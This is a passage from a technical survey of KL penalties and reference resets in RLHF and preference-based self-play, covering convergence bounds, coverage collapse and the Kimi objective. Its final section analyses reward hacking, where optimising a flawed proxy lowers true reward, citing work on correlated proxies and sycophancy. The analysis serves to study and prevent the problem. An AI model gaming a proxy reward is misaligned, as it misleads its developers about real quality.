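At a constant step size, the general bound levels off at 2η/β, partly because the policy plays against the mixture rather than itself and so settles slightly away from the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step size as η_t = 2/(β(t+2)), which keeps the divergence after T updates to at most 8/(β²(T+1)). With this bound, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates at β = 0.1 and 800,000 at β = 0.01. A weaker anchor gives an equilibrium that is harder to beat, but the policy needs many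 more updates before it is guaranteed to be close to it.

### Other ways of combining the two penalties

It is hard to sample from a geometric mixture of two language models, because normalising it would require a sum over all possible responses. The Nash-MD experiments only approximate the mixture. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid the problem by using the current policy as the opponent:

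π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π0(y)^(ηβ) π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) exp(ηP(y ≻ π_t)).

This is ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, INPO, also avoids estimating the win rate of each response. It draws pairs of responses from π_t, obtains one judgement per pair, and fits the new policy so that a log-ratio between the preferred and the rejected response is close to η/2. They prove that the policy minimising the expected loss is exactly the one in the formula.

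Conversations with several turns need a further change, because the quality of a reply may depend on what the user says next. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, assume that judges compare only finished conversations. For a reply y in situation x, their algorithm, MTPO, uses a value Q_t(x,y). This is the chance that the finished conversation beats one from the current policy, minus β times the divergence from π0 over the present and later turns. The update at each turn maximises

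η E[Q_t] − ηβ KL(π‖π0) − (1 − ηβ) KL(π‖π_t),

which gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^(ηβ) π_t(y|x)^(1−ηβ) exp(ηQ_t(x,y)).

The opponent in Q_t starts from the beginning of the conversation and may never reach situation x. A reply at x therefore has to compare well with everything the policy might have done, not only with other replies at x.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the policy is a neural network with shared weights. It first analyses plain self-play by gradient steps on the regularised game, which is equivalent to the existing algorithm online IPO. The convergence proof requires β to be above a threshold that depends on how strongly the weights affect the policy. It is still unknown whether convergence itself requires this threshold or only the proof does, but in the paper's simulations the policy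 does not always improve steadily when β is small.

To fix this, they add a penalty with coefficient b toward an earlier policy, π_k, while keeping the penalty toward π0. The learner approximately solves the resulting game, takes the solution as π_{k+1}, and repeats. Each game has a total regularisation of β + b, so a large enough b meets the stability condition even when β is small. But a larger b slows progress from one game to the next. The bound on the divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls by a third per solved game when b = β, but by only 5 per cent when b = 10β.

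Koriyama and Liang relate the necessary amount of per-iteration penalty to how far the preferences are from a single reward. Suppose one approximates every win rate P(y ≻ y′) as closely as possible by a score for y plus a separate score for y′, and let c be the largest error that remains. In their algorithm, the opponent first makes its best regularised reply to the current policy. The policy then replies to the opponent, with a penalty β toward π0 and a penalty b toward its previous version. In this notation, the policy converges to the regularised equilibrium at a geometric rate if

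b ≥ c²/β.

When b = 0, the proof requires c to be smaller than β. In rock-paper-scissors, c is 1/6, so the theorem requires b to be at least 0.28 when β = 0.1 and at least 2.8 when β = 0.01. A weaker fixed anchor therefore requires a stronger penalty toward the previous policy. Koriyama and Liang say that, to their knowledge, some such penalty is necessary for fast last-iterate convergence in general.

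In the rock-paper-scissors game, suppose π0 is uniform and the policy repeatedly makes its best reply to itself with only the fixed anchor. Each update then multiplies a small deviation from uniform by 0.096/β, so the policy converges when β is above 0.096 and spirals away when β is below it. At β = 0.05, deviations nearly double with every update. Adding the per-iteration penalty, as INPO does, makes the policy converge in the same game for any η below about 8.5. The fixed anchor alone can therefore fail because its updates overshoot, which is the opposite of the reason the per-iteration penalty alone can fail.

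These are the guarantees for the regularised game after t policy updates, or after t solved games for the proximal-point method. D_t is the KL divergence of the regularised game's equilibrium from the current policy.

| Method | Bound | Constants and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | D_t ≤ 8/(β²(t+1)) | Shrinking step size |
| INPO | D_t ≤ 32C²/(β²(t+1)) | C is the larger of 1 and βB, where B bounds log-ratios to π0 |
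| MTPO | D_t ≤ 32HM²/(β²(t+1)) | H turns, M bounds the size of Q_t |
| Proximal point | D_t ≤ D_0(1+β/(2b))^(−t) + error | The error depends on how exactly each game is solved |
| Koriyama and Liang | D_t ≤ D_0(1+β/b)^(−t) | b ≥ c²/β |

Zhang and colleagues also bound how far the average policy is from equilibrium in the regularised game, and that bound falls as 1/√T. The rates are not directly comparable, because each proximal-point step involves solving a whole game.

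The constants can also matter more than the rates. The bound on M for MTPO grows with the logarithm of 1 over the smallest probability that π0 gives any reply. For ten turns, β = 0.1 and a rarest reply with probability e^(−100), the guarantee is about five billion divided by t. The Nash-MD bound does not depend on the probability of the rarest reply.

All these bounds assume that the learner has exact values, or good estimates, of how every response fares against the opponent. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which the learner gets only judgements of responses it has sampled, and INPO probably stays far from equilibrium until the number of samples is of order e^(1/(4β)). That is about 12 at β = 0.1 and 72 billion at β = 0.01. The game is a worst case, in which the informative responses are very rare under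 π0.

### Reaching the original equilibrium by resetting the anchor

To reach the equilibrium of the original game, COMAL keeps β constant and repeatedly solves the regularised game, replacing π0 with each solution. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea and calls the reference a magnet, because it attracts the policy during the inner updates. A learner could instead shrink β towards zero, but the games would become harder to solve as β shrank.

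After a reset, the only penalty left is toward an earlier policy, as in the self-play that spiralled outward. But here the new policy has to be the best reply to itself, not to the old policy as in self-play.

The proof that this works is nearly the same as the proof that self-play fails. Let p be the current reference and q the equilibrium of the game regularised towards p, so that q(y) = p(y) exp(P(y ≻ q)/β)/Z. Let p* be an equilibrium of the original game. Then

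KL(p*‖q) − KL(p*‖p) = log Z − P(p* ≻ q)/β.

Averaging log q(y)/p(y) over q gives KL(q‖p) = 1/(2β) − log Z, since q wins half the time against itself. Substituting for log Z,

KL(p*‖q) − KL(p*‖p) = [1/2 − P(p* ≻ q)]/β − KL(q‖p) ≤ −KL(q‖p).

The last step holds because no policy beats p* more than half the time, so P(p* ≻ q) is at least 1/2. Every reset therefore brings the policy closer to p* by at least the divergence between the new and old references.

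In the rock-paper-scissors example with β = 0.1, solving the first game lowers the divergence from 0.057 to 0.031, and solving each later game roughly halves it. Close to the equilibrium, a self-play update with the same coefficient, η = 10, nearly doubles the divergence.

COMAL proves that the sequence of references converges to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the responses that π0 can produce. Magnetic Preference Optimization proves a similar result and extends it to games that the learner solves only approximately. Neither theorem gives a rate for the sequence of resets. Both papers give rates only for solving one regularised game, where mirror descent reduces the divergence by a constant factor per update. In COMAL that factor is 1 − ηβ/2, for step sizes up to β/(β² + 0.5). In Magnetic Preference Optimization it is 1/(1 + ηβ),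 for step sizes up to β divided by the square of a constant that measures how sharply payoffs change.

In practice, it is hard to tell when a language model has solved one of these games, so Wang and colleagues reset the reference after a set number of updates. Tiapkin and colleagues also move a reference in their outer loop, but they always keep the penalty toward π0, so their policy stays at the regularised equilibrium.

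### Experiments with language models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the results. The best version of Nash-MD gave the supervised model a weight of 0.125 in the opponent. It beat ordinary self-play in 59 per cent of comparisons and a model trained on a conventional learned reward in 60 per cent. A model trained only against the supervised model beat it in 94 per cent of comparisons, but beat the reward-trained model in only 15 per cent. Training against a fixed opponent is a single-reward problem, and this model had learned to beat that particular policy.

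Wang and colleagues found something similar in safety training of Gemma-2B. After three rounds of self-play with resets, GPT-4o judged the model's answers better than the supervised model's in 79.5 per cent of comparisons and worse in 9.6 per cent. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play gave 30.1 and 15.7 per cent. The remaining comparisons were ties. General abilities changed much less in a separate run with Llama-3-8B, where four rounds raised the average score on six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

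INPO directly tests removing the fixed anchor. Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised Llama-3-8B model, ran three iterations, and measured win rates against GPT-4-class models on two prompt sets.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| SPPO, self-play without a fixed anchor | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO without the fixed anchor | 41.6% | 36.5% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% |

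The anchor added about one point on each. Three iterations are too few to reveal a slow cycle, so the anchor could still matter in a longer run. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations and reported that COMAL won more than half of its comparisons with INPO, iterative IPO and DPO. In a synthetic game with three responses, COMAL was the only method they tried that converged to the original equilibrium.

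The results for Nash Prox, the practical version of the proximal-point method, give some evidence about the penalty toward the previous policy. Nash Prox uses a moving average of past weights as its second reference, which is its main implementation difference from online IPO. With Gemma-3-4B, it beat online IPO in 56.3 per cent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 1.7 points.

The multi-turn experiments provide little evidence about the penalty toward the previous policy, because Lang and colleagues omitted it and relied on the fixed anchor for stability. They trained a teacher model to converse with a simulated student. A variant that plays against a Nash-MD mixture beat multi-turn training on a learned reward in 71 per cent of comparisons using a 770-million-parameter model, and in 86 per cent using a 3-billion-parameter one. The Nash-MD implementation also omitted the penalty toward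 the previous policy, so its results test the choice of opponent more than the mirror descent step.

Wang and colleagues also found that resetting the reference did clearly better than keeping it fixed. They attribute this to the policy reaching the equilibrium of the original game instead of the regularised one. But resetting also lets the policy move further from π0, so a smaller β with a fixed reference might have given some of the gain.

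## Approximate training: why the route to the optimum matters

Real training takes small, noisy gradient steps instead of exact updates, and moves on from each subproblem before fully solving it. Huang and colleagues show that training with gradient steps can be exponentially slow, even when the starting policy is good and every gradient is exact.

### How the best response can disappear while the reward rises

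They judge a starting policy by its coverage, which they measure as

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability that the policy gives an optimal response).

For a single prompt, C is the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce an optimal response, so a lower C means better coverage. With C = 6, drawing 26 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward finds an optimal response more than 99 per cent of the time. Training should be able to exploit good coverage like this. Huang and colleagues call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows only polynomially with C, 1/ε and the complexity of the set of policies, where ε is the permitted gap to the highest reward.

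REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build, does not meet this standard. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per response, its logit, which is its log-probability before normalisation. A gradient step with learning rate α adds

α π(y) (r(y) − E[r])

to the logit of y. An exact mirror descent step adds ηr(y), however rare the response is. Because the gradient step contains the factor π(y), a rare response gains slowly even if it has the highest reward. A more common response with an above-average reward can gain faster, and normalisation then makes the rare one rarer still.

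The demonstration problem has one response with reward 1, one with reward 0.8, and 100 with reward 0. Exact gradient steps with a learning rate of 1 and no penalty give the following results.

| Gradient steps | Best response | Runner-up | Other 100 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.333 | 0.604 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.717 | 0.248 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.877 | 0.107 | 0.72 |

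In this coverage collapse, the expected reward more than doubles while the best response loses nearly three-quarters of its probability. A single exact mirror descent step with η = 0.78 would have raised that probability from 0.063 to 0.100, and no exact step can lower it.

Collapse slows training because the best response's contribution to the gradient shrinks as its probability falls. Once the policy concentrates on the second-best response, the gradient becomes tiny and the expected reward stays near 0.8 for a long time. The fixed-anchor objective is concave in the probabilities, so every local maximum is a global one, but training adjusts the logits, and the objective is not concave in those.

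To prove how bad this can get, Huang and colleagues construct a problem for each ε up to 1/64. The best response has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/6. The runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and probability 1/3, and at least 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half. C is therefore 6 for every ε. For any learning rate α up to 1/5, REINFORCE with exact gradients needs at least

exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α√ε)

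steps before the policy stays within ε of the highest reward. The expected reward rises at every step during the collapse, so the reward curve gives no warning.

With α = 0.2, the bound is about 57 billion steps for ε = 0.0001. For ε = 0.01 it is less than one step, so the theorem implies nothing for a target that loose. The researchers gave the demonstration problem a larger reward gap and a rarer best response than the problem in the proof to make the plateau easier to see.

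### Why a fixed anchor does not prevent the collapse

The lower bound also holds with a KL penalty toward π0, for any coefficient β. A strong penalty would protect coverage, but the optimum of the penalised objective would then fall too far short of the highest reward.

In the constructed problem, choosing the runner-up costs 3ε. A policy within ε of the highest reward must therefore choose the best response at least two-thirds of the time, which makes it at least twice as common as the runner-up. Under π0 it is half as common, so the ratio has to rise fourfold. The reward-tilted target multiplies the ratio by exp(3ε/β), and this reaches 4 only if

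β ≤ 3ε / log 4 ≈ 2.2ε.

A penalty this weak does little during the collapse. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the best response has become a thousand times rarer, relative to the runner-up, than it was under π0. The penalty then adds only 0.015 to the best response's advantage over the runner-up, while the reward gap driving the collapse, between the runner-up and the worthless responses, is almost 1. The gradient also multiplies the best response's advantage by its probability, so the correction weakens as that response becomes rarer.

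The anchor limits how far coverage can fall. Without a penalty, the minimum number of steps grows as exp(1/(16ε)) instead of exp(1/(4√ε)). For ε = 0.001 and α = 0.2, the lower bound is 4 × 10²⁵ steps without a penalty and about 680 steps when a penalty is allowed. The penalty's pull grows with the logarithm of the lost probability and eventually stops the fall, but by then coverage is exponentially worse.

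### Resetting the reference and solving easier problems

Huang and colleagues propose Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD) as a remedy. In each round, APMD resets the reference to the current policy π_t and trains towards the exact mirror descent update. It moves to the next round once the policy is close enough to that update. The penalty within a round can be strong because no single round has to reach the highest reward.

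After T rounds, the gap to the highest reward is at most

log(2C) / (ηT),

where C is the coverage of π0. This is almost the same bound as for exact updates. It requires the policy at the end of every round to have a KL divergence from that round's exact update of at most

1 / (64 C T² log(eT)).

For most prompts, the policy then also produces optimal responses at least half as often as π0 did, throughout training.

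The tolerance is small because errors in the log-probabilities add up across rounds. To keep the total bounded over T rounds, each error must be of order 1/T. The KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so it must be of order 1/T². The factor C appears because the KL divergence weights each error by probability. If optimal responses have a total probability of 1/C, even a large error in their probability adds little to the divergence.

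Getting within ε takes log(2C)/(ηε) rounds. With C = 6, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 249 rounds, and each must end within about 6 billionths of a nat of its exact update. "Most prompts" then means at least 80 per cent. No one would train a language model to such precision, but this condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

The theorem assumes a way to solve the subproblems, so Huang and colleagues also analyse complete algorithms. PPO-NoClip, their simplified PPO without clipping, draws one batch from π_t in each round and takes many gradient steps on the expected reward minus (1/η) KL(π‖π_t). It multiplies each sampled response's contribution by the importance weight π(y)/π_t(y) to correct for changes in the policy since the batch was drawn.

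The analysis covers policies whose logits are weighted sums of d fixed features, and it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector. With η = 1/B, and leaving out constants and logarithms, PPO-NoClip needs

C B³ / ε³

gradient steps, and about d times as many samples. The number of rounds is proportional to B/ε, and each takes about CB²/ε² steps.

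These rounds avoid the plateau because the strong penalty keeps the current policy close to both the reference and the round's target. This keeps every response from becoming so rare, relative to its probability under the target, that the gradient vanishes before the subproblem is solved. The proof bounds the relevant probability ratios by e⁴ and e⁸, or about 55 and 3,000. These bounds don't depend on ε, though they are fairly large.

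For moderate ε, the two theorems do not establish which method is faster. In the constructed problem with ε = 0.0001, the upper bound for PPO-NoClip is of order 10¹³ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while the lower bound for REINFORCE is 6 × 10¹⁰ steps. With ε = 0.00001, the upper bound for PPO-NoClip is of order 10¹⁶ and the lower bound for REINFORCE is of order 10³⁴, so the advantage of resets is clear.

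The demonstration problem gives more direct evidence. For REINFORCE, Huang and colleagues used the strongest fixed anchor whose optimum was safely within 0.01 of the highest reward, with a coefficient of β = 0.042. APMD used a coefficient of 1.28, about 30 times as large.

| Method | Gradient steps per reset | Steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a fixed anchor | No resets | 7,364 |
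| APMD | 100 | 2,911 |
| APMD | 10 | 520 |

Exact updates of the same size would need 30 rounds to reach 0.99. With 100 steps per reset, APMD reached it during its 30th round, so it was solving each subproblem almost exactly. In this case, solving each subproblem only roughly, with 10 steps per reset, took 52 rounds but less than a fifth as many gradient steps.

A round can also have too few gradient steps. As in MDPO, the KL penalty has no effect on the first step of a round, so with one step per reset the algorithm is plain REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues point out that practical recipes often take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, and many also leave out the penalty.

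This experiment has 102 possible responses, exact gradients and no neural network. All the runs used a learning rate of 1, the largest of the three that the researchers tried and five times the limit in their lower bound. Training was fastest at that rate in their preliminary runs, so a larger one might have changed the comparison.

### What clipping does and what the KL penalty does

The PPO paper presented clipping and a KL penalty as alternatives, but they solve different problems in Huang and colleagues' analysis. The penalty determines the target of each round and keeps the optimisation manageable, while clipping limits the noise from reusing a batch.

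If a response has become 1,000 times as likely since the policy generated it, its reward gets an importance weight of 1,000 in the estimate, and a few such responses can dominate the batch. Clipping caps their contribution. For linear policies, a strong enough penalty already bounds the importance weights, so clipping adds nothing, but a more complex network may have no such bound.

A theorem for that case covers PPO-Lite, which has both clipping and a KL penalty toward π_t. If rewards lie between −R and R and η = 1/R, the number of samples needed is of order C R³/ε³ times the logarithm of the number of available policies. This holds however large the importance weights become, but it assumes that each round nearly maximises its clipped objective. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient steps can reach that near-maximum, because the clipped objective has kinks at the thresholds.

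The exact update can change a response's probability by any factor from exp(−2ηR) to exp(2ηR), which is 0.14 to 7.4 when η = 1/R. A narrower clipping range could exclude the exact solution, so the clipping range and the penalty coefficient should be tuned together, with a stronger penalty allowing tighter clipping. A limit of 1.2 on the ratio for a whole response would correspond to η = 0.09/R.

Ordinary PPO applies its band to single tokens, which is a much weaker restriction. If every token's ratio in a 100-token response rose to 1.2, the whole response would become about 80 million times as likely. Clipping also does not stop a ratio from leaving the band. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that it removes the gradient of a token that has moved too far but does not pull the token back. *OR Else* adds that the policy can keep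 drifting afterwards, because tokens share weights and later batches bring new updates. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question.

A KL penalty pulls the policy back, but it may not be the best penalty for single tokens. Yao and colleagues object to limits based on ratios because a rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 is a hundredfold change that moves almost no probability, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a small change in ratio that moves a lot. In their experiments, standard KL penalties sometimes did worse than their own penalty, which depends on the absolute change in a token's probability. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' expectation that other divergences could also keep each round local.

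### The previous policy inside a squared loss

Moonshot AI's Kimi models use a per-iteration penalty that is easy to miss, because their objective has no separate KL term. To see where it is, rearrange the formula for the exact update:

(1/η) log [π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)] = r(y) − b*, where b* = (1/η) log Z_t.

The left side is the scaled change in the log-probability of y, and the right side is its reward minus a baseline that is the same for every response. One can therefore find the update by regression: draw responses from π_t and train the new policy to minimise the average of

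( (1/η) log [π(y) / π_t(y)] − r(y) + b )².

With b = b*, the exact update is the only policy with zero loss. This update changes the log-ratio of two responses by η when their rewards differ by 1, so a small η keeps the policy near π_t, as a large KL coefficient would. The method needs no importance weights because it fits the log-ratios on responses from π_t.

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du et al., 2025) takes the current model as the reference at the start of each iteration and minimises a loss of this form. The negative gradient of the loss combines an ordinary policy gradient, with the baseline subtracted from the reward, and a term that pulls the squared log-ratios towards zero. The method also resets the optimiser at every iteration, since its accumulated state belongs to the previous subproblem.

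The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that builds on this work. Some of K2's rewards come from automatic checks, such as unit tests on code, while rewards for subjective tasks come from the model comparing its own responses in pairs. The team also measured how often the supervised model solved each mathematics and logic problem within several attempts, and kept only the moderately difficult ones. In effect, this selects prompts for which π0 has reasonable coverage.

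The regression uses b*, which is unknown. K1.5 considered replacing it with either an estimate from sampled responses or the mean reward of those responses. K2 uses the mean. The mean is never above b*, and the difference shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. At π0 in the running example, the mean proxy reward is 0.31, while b* is 0.446 with η = 1 and 0.322 with η = 0.1.

With the wrong baseline, no policy fits perfectly. At η = 1, for example, an exact fit with the mean baseline would require probabilities that add up to 1.146.

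| First update from π0, η = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact update | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 |
| Best fit with the mean as baseline | 0.478 | 0.485 | 0.037 |

The compromise stays closer to π0 because the loss includes an additional penalty for leaving π_t. The average of the log-ratio log[π(y)/π_t(y)] over responses from π_t is −KL(π_t‖π). Separating this average from the variation around it splits the loss into two terms. The first measures how well the differences between log-ratios match the differences between rewards, and only the exact update makes it zero. The second is the additional penalty, KL(π_t‖π)²/η².

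Huang and colleagues treat this term as a bias and control it with a stronger penalty, making η proportional to √ε. Smaller steps require more rounds, so the number of gradient steps grows as 1/ε^(7/2), compared with 1/ε³ for PPO-NoClip. Estimating b* instead allows a larger η and brings the growth in gradient steps back to 1/ε³, but each prompt then needs about 1/ε responses, so the total number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴. The mean baseline is biased, but it makes the loss convex for linear policies.

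Comparing responses in pairs avoids the problem. The existing method REBEL fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, so b* cancels. When both responses come from π_t, the exact update is again the only policy with zero loss, and the method achieves the 1/ε³ rate for both gradient steps and samples.

REBEL preserves coverage here only because its log-ratios use π_t. If π0 replaces π_t in the denominator, the loss becomes a version of online DPO, which also learns from pairs of fresh responses but keeps a fixed reference. If each gradient step uses a new batch, the gradient of this loss is proportional to that of the fixed-anchor objective, so the policy can collapse in the same way.

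### Why a biased baseline can help

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, see the same bias as an advantage. They prove that the best fit with the mean baseline is exactly the policy that maximises

E[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) − (ηλ/2) χ²(π‖π_t),

where χ²(π‖π_t) is the average of (π(y)/π_t(y) − 1)² over responses from π_t. The χ² divergence grows with the square of the probability ratio and so strongly discourages large increases. Nobody sets its weight λ by hand. It is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it changes as the policy improves.

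With rewards of 0 and 1, let p be the share of correct responses. As the KL coefficient shrinks, ηλ approaches p(1 − p), so the χ² penalty remains even when the KL penalty has almost vanished. Moving to a policy that is always correct would gain 1 − p in reward and incur a χ² penalty of about (1 − p)²/2. This penalty offsets nearly half the gain when p is small and almost none of it when p is close to 1, so it restrains updates most when the model solves few problems. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, one exact update would raise a success rate of either 1 or 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent, but with the mean baseline the same update raises them to 38 and 90 per cent respectively.

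This caution is useful because a small sample gives a poor estimate of b*. Suppose the KL coefficient is 0.05 and the baseline for an incorrect response comes from 15 other responses. If none of them is correct, both methods leave the response's target log-probability unchanged. If one is correct, the method that estimates b* lowers the target by 17.3, while the mean baseline lowers it by only 1.3. When correct responses are rare, the first method's target therefore depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include one.

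Xu and colleagues compared the methods by training Qwen models on mathematics problems and testing them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Most runs took 16 gradient steps on each batch, but the on-policy run generated a new batch for every step.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO, which clips whole-response ratios | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| On-policy gradient | 18.5% | – |
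| Mean baseline, best setting | 19.6% | 44.0% |

Training with an estimate of b* was unstable and could collapse even with a much larger KL coefficient. This supports the sampling noise explanation. The mean baseline also trained about 4.5 times as fast per token as the on-policy method, because generating large batches is more efficient.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The two competitions have only 60 problems in total. On the smaller model, KL coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 gave 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6 per cent, so differences of two points may be noise. The lead over GRPO is much larger than two points, but GSPO matched the mean baseline on the larger model. All the methods in the table limit changes relative to a recent policy or generate fresh data at every step, so the results do not compare a moving reference with a fixed one.

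### What the guarantees leave out

Huang and colleagues treat a whole response as one action and do not cover multi-turn tasks. Their guarantees that cover both samples and gradient steps apply only to linear policies on fixed features. Such a policy can represent every exact update because the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Fine-tuning a language model also changes the features, and the network may be unable to represent the exact update.

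The theory also defines success by the reward that training optimises. The optimal response is the one that scores highest, and coverage is good when the policy readily produces it. With a learned reward, that response may be bad. In the running example it is C, which π0 produces once in 100 attempts on average. Ten plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 1 raise the probability of B to 92 per cent and lower that of C to 0.7 per cent, for a true reward of 0.91, but coverage as the theory defines it has deteriorated. Four exact mirror descent steps with η = 1 raise C to 64 per cent, and the true reward falls to −0.30. Plain gradient ascent would eventually reach C as well, but only after a long plateau on B, the better response.

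## Optimising a flawed reward: what each penalty predicts

With exact updates and a fixed proxy reward, both penalties move the policy along the same curve of tilted policies. In the running example, that curve ends at C, the worst response, but the true reward rises at first and then falls. One formula gives the slope of the true reward at every point on the curve.

### The true reward along the curve

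Let g(y) be the true reward of response y, and let E_s be an average over responses from π_s, the policy with tilt s. A small increase in s changes each probability at the rate

dπ_s(y)/ds = π_s(y) (r(y) − E_s[r]),

so a response gains probability when its proxy reward is above the current average. Multiplying by g(y) and summing over all responses gives

dE_s[g]/ds = E_s[g r] − E_s[g] E_s[r] = Cov_s(g, r).

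This is the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the current policy. It is positive when responses with above-average proxy rewards also tend to have above-average true rewards. Replacing g with r gives the variance of r, which cannot be negative, so the proxy reward never falls. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to state when a proxy improves while the true value stalls or declines.

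| Tilt s | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 1.58 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.17 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 1.63 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| Limit | 2 | −1 | 0 |

At the peak, the policy produces A, B and C about 30, 60 and 10 per cent of the time. The average of g times r is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the product of their averages, 0.5 × 0.8, so the covariance is zero. Before the peak, most of the variation in reward is between A and B, which the proxy ranks correctly. As A disappears, the remaining variation is between B and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

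This proxy would look good if checked on the supervised model's own responses, since its correlation with the true reward under π0 is 0.80. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's. In the example, this happens once s passes 2.73. In their traffic simulator, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times when people drive normally, but a policy may maximise average speed by blocking the motorway's on-ramps.

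The total change over a finite tilt has a closed form too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives it for any quantity g:

E_s[g] − E_0[g] = Cov_0(g, exp(s r)) / Z.

Everything on the right is an average over π0, so in principle one can predict the effect of training from the supervised model's samples alone. The prediction is accurate only if those samples include enough of the rare, high-scoring responses. At s = 4, C accounts for 64 per cent of Z but only one sample in a hundred. A set of fifty samples has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no C, and a typical set without it would predict a true reward near 0.96 instead of −0.30.

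The true reward can rise again after it falls, so a fall doesn't prove that further optimisation can never help. Suppose the running example also includes a response D with a proxy reward of 3, a true reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million. The true reward then peaks near 0.50, falls to about −0.80 near s = 6.4 and climbs again towards 1, though it would be unwise to rely on a response like D existing. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, for a broad class of families that includes tilted ones. Their only conditions on the true reward are that it is bounded and non-negative, which seems too general. (Adding 1 to every true reward in the example would make them non-negative without moving the turning points.)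 For tilted policies, the true reward does have a single peak if the average true reward at each level of the proxy first rises and then falls with the proxy, as it does for A, B and C.

### Where each penalty leaves the policy

With a fixed anchor, the policy stops at s = 1/β, so the best coefficient in the example is about 0.63. At β = 1 the policy stops short of the best point, with a true reward of 0.46, and at β = 0.5 it stops slightly past it, with 0.47. Any β below 0.37 gives a policy worse than the supervised model, however well the optimiser works.

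A per-iteration penalty has no such stopping point. With η = 0.1, the true reward peaks at the 16th update and drops below its starting value at the 28th. A smaller η delays both events proportionally but doesn't prevent them. Stopping at the 16th update gives nearly the same policy as the best fixed anchor, and the developer can decide when to stop by measuring the true reward during the run.

No single β or number of updates can suit every prompt. If the proxy equals the true reward on some prompts, more tilt always helps on those, while on prompts like the running example the tilt should stop at 1.58.

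One can look for the peak without training a separate model for each β. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses from π0 (one plus a Poisson variable) and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its divergence from π0 exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same expected reward by at most 0.007 nats, so raising the average number of draws approximates moving along the curve. Their HedgeTune procedure chooses the best optimisation strength using responses with both proxy and true scores, so it still needs some access to the true reward.

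Suppose closeness to π0 is a goal in its own right, so that a developer would ideally maximise E[g] − β KL(π‖π0). By the shortfall identity, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also derives, training on r instead falls short of the maximum by β times the policy's KL divergence from the target tilted by g. In the running example, the shortfall is 0.10 at β = 1 and 1.67 at β = 0.25. Nearly all the divergence comes from C, whose probability rises under the proxy but would have fallen under the true reward.

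### Limiting distance and limiting speed

A fixed anchor also gives a guarantee that requires no knowledge of g except its range. The total variation distance between two policies, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. If the true reward has range G, moving from π0 to π changes its average by at most G × TV. Pinsker's inequality says that TV is at most √(KL/2), so

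|E_π[g] − E_0[g]| ≤ G √(KL(π‖π0)/2).

The KL divergence of the reward-tilted target π* from π0 is at most R/β, where R is the range of the proxy reward r. The same bound holds for any policy that scores at least as well as π0 on the penalised objective, so training need not reach the target. For the target itself, KL(π*‖π0) is also at most R²/(8β²), which is a sharper bound when β is large. This follows because the derivative of the divergence with respect to s = 1/β is s times the variance of r under the tilted policy, and that variance is at most R²/4. By Pinsker's inequality, the true reward then changes by at most GR/(4β), where G is the range of the true reward.

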